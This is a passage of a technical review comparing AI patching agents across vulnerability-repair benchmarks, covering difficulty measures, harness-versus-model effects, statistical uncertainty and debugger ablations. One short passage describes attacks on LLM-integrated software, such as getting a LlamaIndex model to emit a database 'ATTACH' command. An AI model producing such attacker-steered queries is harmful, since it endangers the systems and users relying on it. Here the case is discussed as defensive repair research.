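One study, *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026), has checked whether severity accounts for a difference in repair rates. It collected 116 flaws from software that uses language models. In 41 of them, the attack works through the model, for example by getting it to write a harmful database query that the program then runs. The other 75 are mostly conventional flaws, such as a file path that leads outside the permitted folder.

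Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of repair tool and model. On average, these repaired 25.8% of the flaws that involve a language model and 36.6% of the others. They also report a 15.5-point gap with "conventional software vulnerabilities", but this comparison is unsound because six of the seven published scores it uses come from SWE-bench, a benchmark of ordinary bugs.

The flaws that involve a model are more severe, with 51.2% rated critical. To see whether severity explained their lower repair rate, the team compared the odds of repair (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) before and after adjusting for CVSS score. The odds for flaws involving a model were 0.578 times those for the other flaws before the adjustment and 0.557 times after it, so severity doesn't seem to explain the gap.

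Other differences might explain the gap. When the study adjusted for repair tool, programming language, severity and year together, the ratio rose to 0.776. Ma and colleagues take this as confirmation that flaws involving a model are harder to repair. But the uncertainty around the first estimate ran from 0.350 to 0.957, and a similar margin around 0.776 would include 1, the value for no difference. The study also did not adjust for patch size. The median official fix changed 43 lines for flaws involving a model and 14 for the others, so these flaws may be harder partly because they need larger fixes.

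A flaw in LlamaIndex, a library for connecting language models to data, illustrates what can make a vulnerability difficult to repair. An attacker could get the model to write a query containing the database command `ATTACH`, which creates files. The repair agent blocked queries that contained dangerous words, but this also blocked harmless queries with "attach" in a name. The developers instead configured the database to block the action, however the query was worded.

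### Distance between the crash and the cause

For flaws that crash the program, Shen and colleagues measure how far the fix is from the crash. They run the PoC and record two chains of function calls: the one that leads to the code the developers patched, and the one that leads to the crash. The overlap is then:

overlap = functions in both chains / functions in either chain

Suppose a program reaches the patched code through `main`, `load` and `parse`, and crashes after calling `main`, `load`, `render`, `draw` and `copy`. The two call chains share two of their six distinct functions, an overlap of one third. PatchBench accepts a vulnerability only if the overlap is at most one half and the patched functions are outside the crash chain.

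The measure is objective, but it treats all functions alike. A fix in a neighbouring function and a fix in a different part of the program can have the same overlap, although the second probably takes much more reasoning.

PatchBench can't show how much the distance between the crash and the fix adds to difficulty, because it has no fixes near the crash to compare with. Other evidence is modest. In CRSBench, agents did only somewhat worse when the fix was in a different file from the crash. Shi and colleagues found that all their systems did well on heap buffer overflows, where the crash is usually at the place that needs fixing. EviRepair's lead was largest for uses of freed memory and null pointers, where the mistake often happens long before the crash. But they compared types of flaw and did not measure the distance for each task.

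### The share of agents that fail

The fourth definition needs no information about the code. If most agents fail on a task, it counts as hard. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecProbe*, use a more refined version from educational testing, called item response theory. It estimates an ability for each agent and a difficulty for each task, on the same scale:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

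The number a describes how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones. An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. With a = 1, the chance is 73% for an agent whose ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% for an agent one unit below. Unlike a simple failure rate, this measure of difficulty depends on whether the agents that failed were strong or weak.

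Both versions are circular as explanations of failure. If a task counts as hard because the agents failed on it, saying that they failed because it was hard only repeats that they failed. The definition is still useful, for example for choosing tasks that will show a difference between two agents. Researchers can also use difficulty measured with one group of agents to predict how another group will perform, and then test that prediction.

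Difficulty measured this way also depends on the test conditions. In 2025, all 13 systems failed to repair the same 132 of PatchEval's 230 vulnerabilities when each had a single attempt. But Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 134 of the 230 when it was told why a patch had failed and could revise it over ten rounds, so a 2025 model could repair at least 36 of those 132. In 2026, EviRepair with DeepSeek-4.1-Flash repaired 205, including at least 107 of the 132 if the tests stayed the same.

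### SecProbe's matched tasks

Researchers can avoid the circularity by setting the difficulty before any agent tries the task. Luo and colleagues did this, using AI agents to write the programs and plant the flaws. They made 30 groups of three tasks. The tasks in each group shared a type of flaw and a kind of software, and differed only in their difficulty settings. GPT-5.6 Sol tried each of the 90 tasks five times.

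| Level | Runs that passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66 of 150 | 44.0% |
| Medium | 41 of 150 | 27.3% |
| Hard | 20 of 150 | 13.3% |

In 22 of the 30 groups, the results followed the intended order from Easy to Hard. With only five runs per task, chance could account for some of the exceptions.

Luo and colleagues also changed one group of settings at a time. Making the repository more complex lowered the pass rate by 8.0 points. More complex vulnerabilities, with more flaws and more ways to attack them, lowered it by 13.3 points. A more demanding evaluation, with more hidden tests and more kinds of exploit, lowered it by 10.0 points. That last drop reflects stricter checking, since the agent faces the same flaws in the same code.

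SecProbe's tasks contain three to seven flaws, and a run passes only if the agent fixes all of them and breaks nothing. This rule explains part of the effect of having more flaws. An agent with an independent 80% chance of fixing each flaw would fix all of them in 51% of runs with three flaws and 21% of runs with seven. Incomplete repairs were the most common failure across the wider benchmark, at 96 of the 253 failed attempts that the team classified.

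The strict rule also helps explain why the best of 18 combinations of model and agent software passed only 28.3% of SecProbe's 353 tasks. The programs are small, with a median of about 1,000 lines, compared with an average of 482,000 in the original SEC-bench tasks. The matched groups are good evidence that these settings affect the pass rate, but the size of each effect may differ in large, human-written projects.

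### The 67 tasks that no agent solved

Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on PatchBench's 213 tasks, and 67 of the tasks (31%) were not solved by any agent. These tasks may be very hard, or the checks may be rejecting good patches.

Most of the tasks that all 11 agents failed are probably hard. Each task has at least one solution, because the reference patch passes every check. Raising the spending limit hardly helped, and a fault in one agent's software can't explain why all 11 failed. The strongest evidence is the team's manual review, which found that all 18 Codex patches rejected only by the output comparison were wrong. Fifteen left or caused incorrect behaviour because they changed code downstream of the mistake, and three rejected valid inputs.

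However, that review covered one agent and one check, and did not focus on the 67 unsolved tasks. A valid fix could still fail because it handles an unusual input differently from the reference patch, for example by rejecting a damaged file that the reference version opens. Gatti Pinheiro's benchmark had this kind of problem, as five of its security tests rejected valid fixes. Some of the difficulty may also be artificial, because Shen and colleagues added confusing code around each flaw when they rewrote it.

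Engineers could settle the question by writing their own fixes for the 67 tasks without seeing the reference patches. If reviewers judged a fix correct but it failed the checks, the checks would be too strict for that task. If the fix passed, the task would be solvable but beyond the agents tested. Until someone does this, the 67 are best described as unsolved, a number that testing more agents or repeating runs can only reduce.

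### How the mix of tasks changes a ranking

Agents have different strengths, so the share of hard tasks in a benchmark can affect which one ranks first. For example, if Agent A is better at easy tasks and Agent B at hard ones, raising the share of hard tasks can move B ahead of A.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks fixed | 90% | 80% |
| Hard tasks fixed | 20% | 40% |
| Overall, with 80 easy and 20 hard tasks | 76% | 72% |
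| Overall, with 20 easy and 80 hard tasks | 34% | 48% |

Neither agent changed between the two tests. Agent A leads when more than two thirds of the tasks are easy, and agent B leads when fewer are.

Comparing scores from different benchmarks is even riskier. An Agent C that fixed 95% of easy tasks and 45% of hard ones would beat A on both. But if C were tested only on the harder benchmark, it would score 55%, and a reader who compared this with A's 76% on the easier benchmark would wrongly conclude that A is better. Publishing separate rates for easy and hard tasks prevents this mistake, as long as both benchmarks define "easy" and "hard" in the same way.

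Shi and colleagues found that, with the model GLM-5.2, Codex beat OpenCode on PatchEval, 67.4% to 60.9%, but lost on SEC-bench, 62.0% to 77.3%. The two benchmarks differ in programming language, type of flaw and the information the agent receives, so difficulty alone may not explain the reversal. In a test that combined them, Codex would come first only if more than about 70% of the tasks came from PatchEval.

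## Comparing models and agents

OpenCode scored 77.3% on SEC-bench using the GLM-5.2 model and a limit of five hours per task. Changing the model, the time limit or the harness (the software around the model, here OpenCode) can change the score, so a gap between a Claude score and a GPT score may come from the harnesses. To measure what a model contributes, researchers have to swap the model and keep the harness, limits and tasks the same, as Le and colleagues did with three Claude models in OpenCode. Measuring a harness requires swapping the harness while keeping the model the same.

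Ideally, a comparison tests every model in every harness, because this also shows whether a harness suits some models better than others. Most published comparisons test only some of these combinations.

### PatchBench's results by agent

Shen and colleagues spent about $6,500 running 11 agents on PatchBench's 213 tasks, all at medium reasoning effort and without web search. The table shows nine of the agents. A task counts as solved if the patch passes every check, and the last column counts patches that stopped the PoC but failed another check.

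| Harness | Model | Solved | Stopped the PoC | Stopped it but failed another check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 97.2% | 81 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.1% | 85 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.8% | 97.7% | 87 |
| Atlantis | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4% | 92.0% | 93 |
| OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.9% | 93.0% | 96 |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.1% | 77.9% | 72 |
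| Buttercup | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.7% | 72.3% | 63 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 42.3% | 96.2% | 115 |
| RoboDuck | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.6% | 46.5% | 36 |

A benchmark that checked only the PoC would misrank these agents. OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped the crash in 205 tasks, two fewer than Codex, but solved 36 fewer. It ranks fourth of the 11 agents by PoC and eighth by tasks solved. Gemini 3.5 Flash, also run in OpenHands, stopped 39 fewer crashes than GPT-5 but solved four more tasks. Four tasks are too few to show that Gemini is better, but GPT-5's 18-point lead on the PoC check disappears under the full checks.

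RoboDuck solved the fewest tasks, but 64% of its patches that stopped the PoC were fully correct, the highest share of any agent. That matters to a maintainer who has to review each patch. RoboDuck lets the model give up when its confidence is low, which probably explains some of this reliability.

### Changing only the model, or only the harness

Running OpenHands with six models isolates the effect of the model. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Sol raised the solved rate from 42.3% to 58.2%, solving 34 more tasks. Going from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.8 added 9.9 percentage points, and going from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash added 12.6. The best and worst of the six models were 26.7 points apart.

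Two models also ran in their own vendor's harness, which shows the effect of the harness.

| Model | In OpenHands | In the vendor's harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 59.2% (Codex) | 1.0 point |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.9% | 56.8% (Claude Code) | 8.9 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol did almost equally well in both harnesses, but Opus 4.8 solved 19 fewer tasks in OpenHands than in Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore leads by 10.3 points in OpenHands but by only 2.4 when each model runs in its vendor's harness. The results don't show why Opus does so much worse in OpenHands. One possible reason is that Anthropic trained it to work with Claude Code's tools.

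Luo and colleagues tested nine models on SecProbe, each in two general-purpose harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and Terminus-2. Switching harnesses changed the pass rates of the three leading models by only about one percentage point. GLM-5.3 passed 26.9% of runs in one and 28.3% in the other, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 25.2% and 26.1%. The strongest and weakest combinations of model and harness were nearly 20 points apart, so on this benchmark the model mattered far more than the harness.

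The ranking also depended on the measure. SecProbe's grader gives partial credit as well, on a scale from 0 to 100. Kimi K3 had the highest average score in both harnesses, while GLM-5.3 had the largest number of complete repairs.

The harness's effect depends on which harnesses are compared. The two in SecProbe are nearly interchangeable. On PatchBench, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate ranged from 29.6% in RoboDuck to 59.2% in Codex, a wider spread than that among the six models in OpenHands.

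### How much of a gap could be chance

A benchmark is a sample of the flaws that an agent might meet, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. For a success rate p measured on n tasks, the usual estimate of this variation is the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Suppose an agent fixes 10 of 20 flaws. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.112, or about 11 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 28% to 72%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 30% to 70%. The agent's true success rate on such flaws could therefore easily be one third or two thirds.

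Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many tasks. The table shows the interval for a score of 50% and how far apart the scores of two agents near 50% must be before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Tasks | 95% interval for a score of 50% | Gap needed between two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% to 70% | 31 points |
| 63 | 38% to 62% | 17 points |
| 213 | 43% to 57% | 9.5 points |
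| 1,000 | 47% to 53% | 4.4 points |

The last column treats the two agents' results as independent. Agents usually work on the same tasks, so a paired test, which compares them task by task, can often detect a smaller gap.

By this standard, the 15.9-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenHands is clearly more than chance. Opus 4.8's 8.9-point gain in Claude Code falls just short, so an effect from the harness is likely but not certain. The top three agents on PatchBench are only 2.4 points apart, too close to rank.

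Picking out the largest gaps after seeing the results makes false positives more likely. Eleven agents form 55 pairs, so even if all the agents were equally good, we would expect two or three pairs to differ "significantly" at the 95% level.

These intervals account for chance but not for faults in the test. GPT-5's 18-point lead over Gemini 3.5 Flash on the PoC check is far too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show which model repairs more vulnerabilities. A gap between two models is trustworthy when both ran in the same harness under the same limits, the check was strict, and the gap is larger than chance would explain. It is more convincing if it recurs on a different set of tasks.

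### Competition systems and general coding agents

Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck, the top three systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, did worse on PatchBench than general coding agents using the same models. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Buttercup solved 42.7% and RoboDuck 29.6%, compared with 58.2% for OpenHands. Atlantis solved 48.4% even though it could use two leading models and had a $20 limit instead of $5.

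Shen and colleagues attribute part of Atlantis's result to its age. It contains several smaller agents that its developers wrote for models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, which planned poorly. One of them, Martian, can change only one function per patch. Another, MultiRetrieval, rewrites the whole set of patches from a fixed template on every attempt. Such rules helped weak models stay on task, but with a strong model they use up the budget and prevent it from exploring the code freely. This explanation is plausible, but Shen and colleagues didn't test it by removing the rules.

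In 50 tasks (23.5%), the part of Buttercup that searches for relevant code found nothing useful, and Buttercup wrote no patch. It solved 91 of the other 163 tasks (56%), close to OpenHands's rate. The 50 tasks may have been harder than average, so fixing the search might not raise Buttercup's overall success rate to OpenHands's level.

PatchBench may also be unusually hard for these systems, because its off-trace fixes disadvantage a system that searches outward from the crash trace.

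Specialised systems can still beat general ones. EviRepair, which Shi and colleagues published in October 2026, diagnoses the flaw and reviews the evidence before it writes a patch. Its success rates were on average 16% higher than those of the systems it was compared with on PatchEval, and 40% higher on SEC-bench. However, it needs more model calls, time and money, and SEC-bench's PoC check can't show how many of the additional patches are correct. The competition systems' poor results are therefore better evidence against old designs than against specialisation.

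### Four designs on 19 Java flaws

Xu and colleagues at Texas A&M University tested Claude Code, a fixed workflow, a single agent and a multi-agent system. The single agent chooses when to search, edit and test, while the multi-agent system divides tasks such as diagnosis, planning and testing between specialized agents. The medians in the table come from the published figures for successful repairs with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

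| Design | Fixed with GPT-5 | Fixed with Sonnet 4.5 | Median tokens | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | not tested | 16 of 19 | 179,000 | 6 minutes |
| Single agent | 12 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 95,000 | 9 minutes |
| Fixed workflow | 12 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 37,000 | 12 minutes |
| Multi-agent system | 13 of 19 | 8 of 19 | 111,000 | 8 minutes |

Only 19 flaws were tested, so Claude Code's lead over the single agent could easily be chance. Its 16-to-8 lead over the multi-agent system is less likely to be chance. Which model does better again depends on the software around it, since GPT-5 fixed five more flaws than Sonnet 4.5 in the multi-agent system but one fewer as a single agent.

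Claude Code had the shortest median time. It also used fewer tokens on average than the single agent with the same model, about 213,000 per successful repair compared with 498,000, because three of the single agent's repairs took between 0.9 and 2.2 million tokens each. These figures only partly support Xu and colleagues' claim that the specialised designs are faster and use fewer tokens than Claude Code.

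Dividing the work between specialists could waste a lot of time and tokens. The multi-agent system with GPT-5 took 53 minutes, 586,000 tokens and 60 calls to its specialists to repair the ZooKeeper flaw that Claude Code failed to fix. The single agent, also with GPT-5, fixed it in about eight minutes with 9,317 tokens.

### Ten configurations on 63 crashes

Team Atlanta tested five models in four harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot. Copilot can run models from several vendors, so the team could compare it with each vendor's own harness.

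The best of the ten configurations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 crashes (71%), and the weakest fixed about 36 (57%). In 2025, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 33 of the same crashes. Among patches that passed the automatic checks, the share that were wrong was about the same in the least reliable of the ten as in 2025.

Team Atlanta concludes that the model matters more than the harness. The clearest difference was between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while harnesses usually differed by only a few patches. Copilot did better than Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and better than Codex CLI with GPT-5.3 Codex, so a vendor's own harness isn't always the best for its model.

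Each configuration was run only once on the 63 tasks, so even the 14-point gap between the best and the worst could be due to chance. The results for individual harnesses are therefore suggestive at most. The progress since 2025 is more convincing, because all ten configurations beat the old result.

Xu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that a system's design matters more than the model alone. The two studies are compatible because Team Atlanta compared four similar coding agents, whereas Xu and colleagues compared very different designs with only two models. PatchBench found that both the model and the system's design had large effects.

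The agents in Team Atlanta's study also tended to fail on the same vulnerabilities. All 145 incorrect patches that passed the automatic checks were for just 34 vulnerabilities. For one variant of a vulnerability in the logging library Log4j2, many agents restricted a dangerous type of lookup to certain protocols, when the correct fix was to disable it. Swapping one leading agent for another may not help much with such vulnerabilities.

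### Newer models on CWE-bench

The newest models in the PatchBench comparison are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In November 2026, *CWE-bench* published results for their successors on 250 tasks in eight programming languages. Each agent receives a project and a description of what an attacker might try, but is not told the type, location or number of the flaws. It has an hour to find and fix them, and a patch must block the exploits without breaking the project's functions. Each agent attempted each task four times independently, at high reasoning effort.

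| Model | Harness | Success in one run | At least one success in four | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | OpenCode | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Antigravity | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | OpenCode | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |
| Grok 4.7 | OpenCode | 54.7% | 71.2% | $2.97 |
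| GLM 5.3 | OpenCode | 42.0% | 63.6% | $0.58 |

The top four models are too close to rank by success in one run. Three of them also ran in different harnesses from the rest, so their scores could reflect the harness as well as the model. Eight of the 11 models ran in OpenCode, and their scores ranged from 42.0% to 66.1%, which again shows that the choice of model has a large effect.

The agents differ more clearly in cost. Four runs of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about $0.16, while four runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $15, yet DeepSeek solved slightly more tasks at least once. To benefit from this, a user would need a reliable way to tell which run produced a successful patch.

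*CWE-bench* emphasises that no agent is best at every type of flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each lead outright in three of the ten classes, Gemini 4 Argon in two and Muse Wonder in one. But each class has only 17 to 40 tasks, so the leader would probably change from class to class even if all four agents were equally good at every type. Comparing which flaws each agent fixed is more informative. Opus 5.5 fixed 33 flaws that GPT-6 Astra never fixed, and GPT-6 Astra fixed 17 that Opus 5.5 never did.

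*CWE-bench* and *PatchBench* use different tasks, give agents different information and check repairs differently. A success rate of 67% on *CWE-bench* therefore doesn't show that agents have improved since *PatchBench*, where the best solved 59%. *CWE-bench* also counts a run as a failure if the model's provider refuses the request, for instance because of a safety filter, which could lower some scores for reasons unrelated to skill.

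### Patching agents in use

In November 2026, Lbath, Suri and colleagues reviewed how well AI systems find and fix vulnerabilities in real software. Their paper is another *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of review), subtitled *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*. AI agents did most of the searching and scoring, and two of the authors checked every step of the resulting timeline.

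The review rates a system as "capable" if most of its patches hold up, and as "expert" if they hold up as often as a specialist's. By October 2025, publicly available agents had reached the capable level at writing patches without human help. Systems open only to selected partners reached the expert level around September 2026.

The expert rating rests on thin evidence, largely a report from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a patching service for partners, that it had to withdraw 0.53% of its fixes. A fix is withdrawn only if someone notices a problem. Many of the bad patches in PatchBench stopped the crash but silently returned wrong results, and such a patch could stay in place for a long time. The 0.53% is therefore best read as a minimum for the share of defective fixes.

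Acceptance by maintainers is stronger evidence because they are responsible for the code afterwards. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. Linux kernel maintainers merged every patch the agent PortGPT submitted, though these patches adapted existing fixes to older versions, which is easier than writing new ones. Projects merged 69% of the patches from Trail of Bits' Patch the Planet programme.

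Models that anyone can download appear to perform almost as well as proprietary models. On PatchEval-Verified, DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 81 to 84% for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark has 230 tasks, so a gap of up to four points could be due to chance. Lbath and colleagues found no direct evidence that downloadable models can patch real software without help, and only infer that they can.

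Better patching agents haven't yet led to visibly faster repairs. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes vulnerability reports to vendors, the median time from report to released fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Many of the flaws that AI systems report also remain open. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 24% of the 2,118 flaws reported through Patch the Planet and 5% of the 3,216 that Anthropic had sent to projects directly, though they probably hadn't had time to fix some of the most recent ones. They had fixed 82 of the 87 flaws reported by Google's Big Sleep. This higher rate may be due to Big Sleep sending far fewer reports, or to differences between the projects it reports on and the others.

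## Results with and without an assisting tool

Many repair systems give the model an assisting tool, such as a debugger or a program that looks up definitions in the code. Papers that introduce such tools usually report large gains. However, they often compare the new system with an older one that used a different model, harness or limit, so part of the gain may come from those differences.

A fair comparison changes only the tool and keeps the tasks, model, limits and oracle the same. To test one component of a larger system, researchers can remove it and keep the rest, which is called an ablation.

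### A paired comparison on 100 tasks

Suppose an agent works on 100 vulnerabilities with a tool, then again without it.

| | Fixed without the tool | Not fixed without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed with the tool | 50 | 15 |
| Not fixed with the tool | 5 | 30 |

The agent fixed 65 vulnerabilities with the tool and 55 without it, a gain of 10 points. The result was the same either way for 80 of the tasks, so the evidence comes from the other 20, which split 15 to 5 in the tool's favour. If the tool had no effect, each of these 20 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven:

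p = 2 × (chance of at most 5 heads in 20 tosses) = 2 × 0.0207 ≈ 0.04

The p-value for this gain is just below 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. A test that treated the two conditions as separate groups of 100 tasks would give p ≈ 0.15, because it would ignore that both groups contain the same tasks.

The two totals are not enough to calculate p. Scores of 65 and 55 could also come from a split of 10 to 0 (p = 0.002) or 40 to 30 (p = 0.28). Papers should therefore publish the result for each task, or at least the four counts in the table.

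A tool can also change the score by speeding up or slowing down runs that finish close to the time limit. Suppose the limit is 60 minutes. If an agent without tools needs 70 minutes to fix a flaw, a debugger that saves 20 minutes turns a timeout into a success. If the agent needs 50 minutes for another flaw, a patch checker that adds 15 minutes of building and testing turns a success into a timeout. With a two-hour limit, the agent would fix both flaws with or without the tools. Since researchers can't tell from a timeout how long the run would have needed, they have to repeat the comparison with a longer limit to find out whether a tool makes repairs possible or only changes their speed.

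### Code navigation and patch checking

*PATCHAGENT*, by Yu, Guo and colleagues, describes a repair agent with two main tools. The first is a language server, a program that code editors use to jump from a name to its definition. The second is a patch checker, which compiles each patch, replays the PoC, runs the functional tests and sends any errors back to the model. The checker also looks for memory leaks, because models sometimes introduced them by deleting the instruction that frees memory instead of fixing the later use of that memory.

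A model can have these tools and still use them badly. In wasm3, a program that runs WebAssembly code, a function called `GetOpInfo` looks up an entry in a table without checking that the entry exists. The crash happens later, in a different function. A basic agent with both tools read three lines around the crash and never looked up `GetOpInfo`. It added a check in the wrong function and kept writing similar patches when the researchers restarted it.

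Yu and colleagues therefore added four aids to help the model use the tools. They tested each aid by switching it off and running GPT-4o on a sample of 75 vulnerabilities.

| Aid switched off | What the aid does | Fixed, of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58 |
| Counterexample feedback | shows the model its failed patches and asks for something different | 53 |
| Report purification | removes clutter from the sanitizer report and explains its terms | 48 |
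| Chain compression | looks up related definitions without waiting for the model to ask | 47 |
| Auto correction | corrects line numbers in the model's requests and patches | 29 |

Auto correction made by far the largest difference. Without it, GPT-4o often failed to produce a correctly formatted patch. Such errors still occur in newer systems. In 2026, Fu and colleagues examined 80 failures of AgenticRepair and found that in 53 of them, `git apply` could not apply the patch to the code.

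The full system fixed five more flaws than the reduced system without counterexample feedback, but the difference could be due to chance. Even if the full system fixed every flaw that the reduced system did, the exact McNemar test would give p = 0.06.

The ablation leaves the language server and the patch checker switched on throughout, so it doesn't measure what either contributes. During the main evaluation, the checker rejected 33,336 patches, 45% for syntax errors, 49% for failing the security test and 6% for breaking a functional test. Checking patches took 74 to 82% of the repair time, which averaged between 29 and about 45 minutes depending on the model, so a short time limit would badly hurt this agent's results.

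PatchAgent reports a 92% success rate, but it counts a vulnerability as fixed if the agent succeeded with at least one of five models, all from 2024. The best single model, Claude 3 Opus, fixed 85%. The agent could also retry against the same kinds of test that determine the final score.

### Debuggers

In *Agent That Debugs*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a debugger, which can pause a program at a chosen line and show its current values. Their system, VulDebugger, also gives the model a "crash-free constraint", a condition that must hold at the crash site for the program not to crash. At each pause, the model compares what the program is doing with what it should be doing.

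One test case is CVE-2016-5321 in the image library libtiff, where a loop fills an array of eight items, numbered 0 to 7. The model paused the program inside the loop and found that the program was about to use item 8, because the loop was set to run nine times. The constraint required the item number to be below 8. The fix is to stop the loop when the array is full.

VulDebugger fixed 30 of 50 vulnerabilities in real C programs, with up to three tries at each. AutoCodeRover, an agent that searches the code but has no debugger, fixed 14 with the same model. The two systems differ in much more than the debugger, so the gap can't be attributed to it alone.

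Liu and colleagues also ran an ablation, but they removed the constraints and kept the debugger. Without the constraints, the agent fixed 22 vulnerabilities, of which the full system also fixed 19 and missed 3. The full system fixed 11 that the reduced one missed. A split of 11 to 3 gives p = 0.06, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

DebugHarness is a better test of the debugger itself. Sun and colleagues gave its agent the standard debugger GDB, the extension pwndbg, which makes the program's memory easier to read, and rr, which records a run and can replay it backwards.

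Replaying a run backwards is useful when the mistake happens long before the crash. In the mruby flaw CVE-2022-1286, the program deletes a method but leaves a reference to it in a cache, then crashes when it later follows that reference. The function that deleted the method has finished by then, so it doesn't appear in the sanitizer's call stack. The agent paused just before the crash, saw that the reference was outdated, and traced it back to the deletion, where the program should have cleared the cache.

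The ablation used DeepSeek-V3.2 on SEC-bench's 200 CVE tasks, with a spending limit of $1 per task.

| Debugging tools | Fixed, of 200 |
|---|---|
| GDB, pwndbg and rr | 179 (89.5%) |
| GDB only | 164 (82.0%) |
| None | 154 (77.0%) |

Sun and colleagues report that both drops are statistically significant, but their test treats the versions as if they had worked on separate sets of tasks. The published totals don't give the paired result, but they limit it. The full version failed 21 tasks, so the version without a debugger can have fixed at most 21 that the full version missed. In that worst case, 46 tasks were fixed only by the full version and 21 only by the version without a debugger, which still gives p of about 0.003. Debugging tools therefore clearly help on this benchmark. Compared with GDB alone, the worst case is 36 to 21, with p ≈ 0.06, so the two additional tools probably help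 too.

The benefit of debugging tools depended on the type of flaw. Removing them lowered the success rate from 90.8% to 70.8% for null pointers and from 86.7% to 70.6% for uses of freed memory. It hardly affected the rate for stack buffer overflows, which are usually clear enough from the sanitizer report. The agent spent a modest share of each repair, 11% on average, using the debugging tools.

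The debugger accounts for less than half of DebugHarness's lead over PatchAgent, on which its design is based. With the same model, PatchAgent scored 57.5%, DebugHarness without any debugger scored 19.5 points higher, and the full DebugHarness scored 32 points higher. Sun and colleagues attribute the rest of the lead to the instructions their agent receives for each type of error. They may be right, but they took PatchAgent's score from another team's experiment, which they say covered only 80 tasks, so differences in the tasks or setup may also have contributed.

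Debuggers can also mislead an agent. Compilers often rearrange a program to make it faster, and the debugger may then show the wrong line or be unable to show a variable. Mostly for this reason, DebugHarness missed five flaws that the version without a debugger fixed. VulDebugger had the same problem with the three flaws that it fixed only when run without constraints. The constraint pointed the model to a variable that the debugger couldn't display, and the model gave up or looked in the wrong place.

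VulDebugger also misdiagnosed CVE-2016-10094, another libtiff flaw. The program ran the suspicious line several times before it crashed, but the agent examined only the first time. The values looked normal then, and the agent wrongly concluded that a variable had never received a value. Its patch still stopped the crash, so it counts as one of the 30 successes.

Liu and colleagues also compared the patches with the developers' fixes. They judged 19 of VulDebugger's 30 patches equivalent, compared with 4 of AutoCodeRover's 14. This suggests VulDebugger's patches were better, though again the whole system, not just the debugger, may be responsible. DebugHarness has no such comparison.

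### Systems that gather context or evidence

AgenticRepair and EviRepair use several agents to investigate a flaw before another agent writes the patch. In AgenticRepair, one agent studies the structure of the code, a second runs the program with tools such as GDB, and a third reads the project's earlier commits. Each writes a short summary for the repair agent.

With GPT-5.2, AgenticRepair fixed 220 of SEC-bench's 300 tasks, 86 more than its strongest baseline. That baseline was a plain agent that used the same model and the same software library, Smolagents. It is a much better control than the original SEC-bench scores, which the paper also uses as baselines.

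Fu and colleagues also tested two smaller models, and the results show how much the tool's benefit depends on the model. The table covers the 200 CVE tasks.

| Model | Plain Smolagents | AgenticRepair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90 | 150 | +60 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69 | 100 | +31 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23 | 20 | −3 |

The weakest model gained nothing from the extra agents. It had to produce the summaries as well as use them, and either task may have been too difficult for it.

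The four agents can take up to 135 steps in total, 75 of them for the repair agent. They used only about 50 on average, so the high step limit probably doesn't explain much of the gain. But they also made more model calls than one agent would in the same number of repair steps. A further baseline would let the plain agent spend the same amount of money, for example on repeated runs.

Removing the summary of the code structure lost three of the 150 fixes, removing the summary of the program's behaviour lost one, and removing the summary of the commit history lost four. Fu and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of context complement each other, but such small losses are better evidence that they overlap or that none of them matters much. To find out which, the researchers would have to remove all three summaries and keep the repair agent.

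Giving all the work to a single agent had a much larger effect, reducing fixes from 150 to 61, fewer than the 90 that plain Smolagents made with the same model. Fu and colleagues suggest that one agent can't cope with so much information from different sources. If so, adding tools to an agent can make it perform worse.

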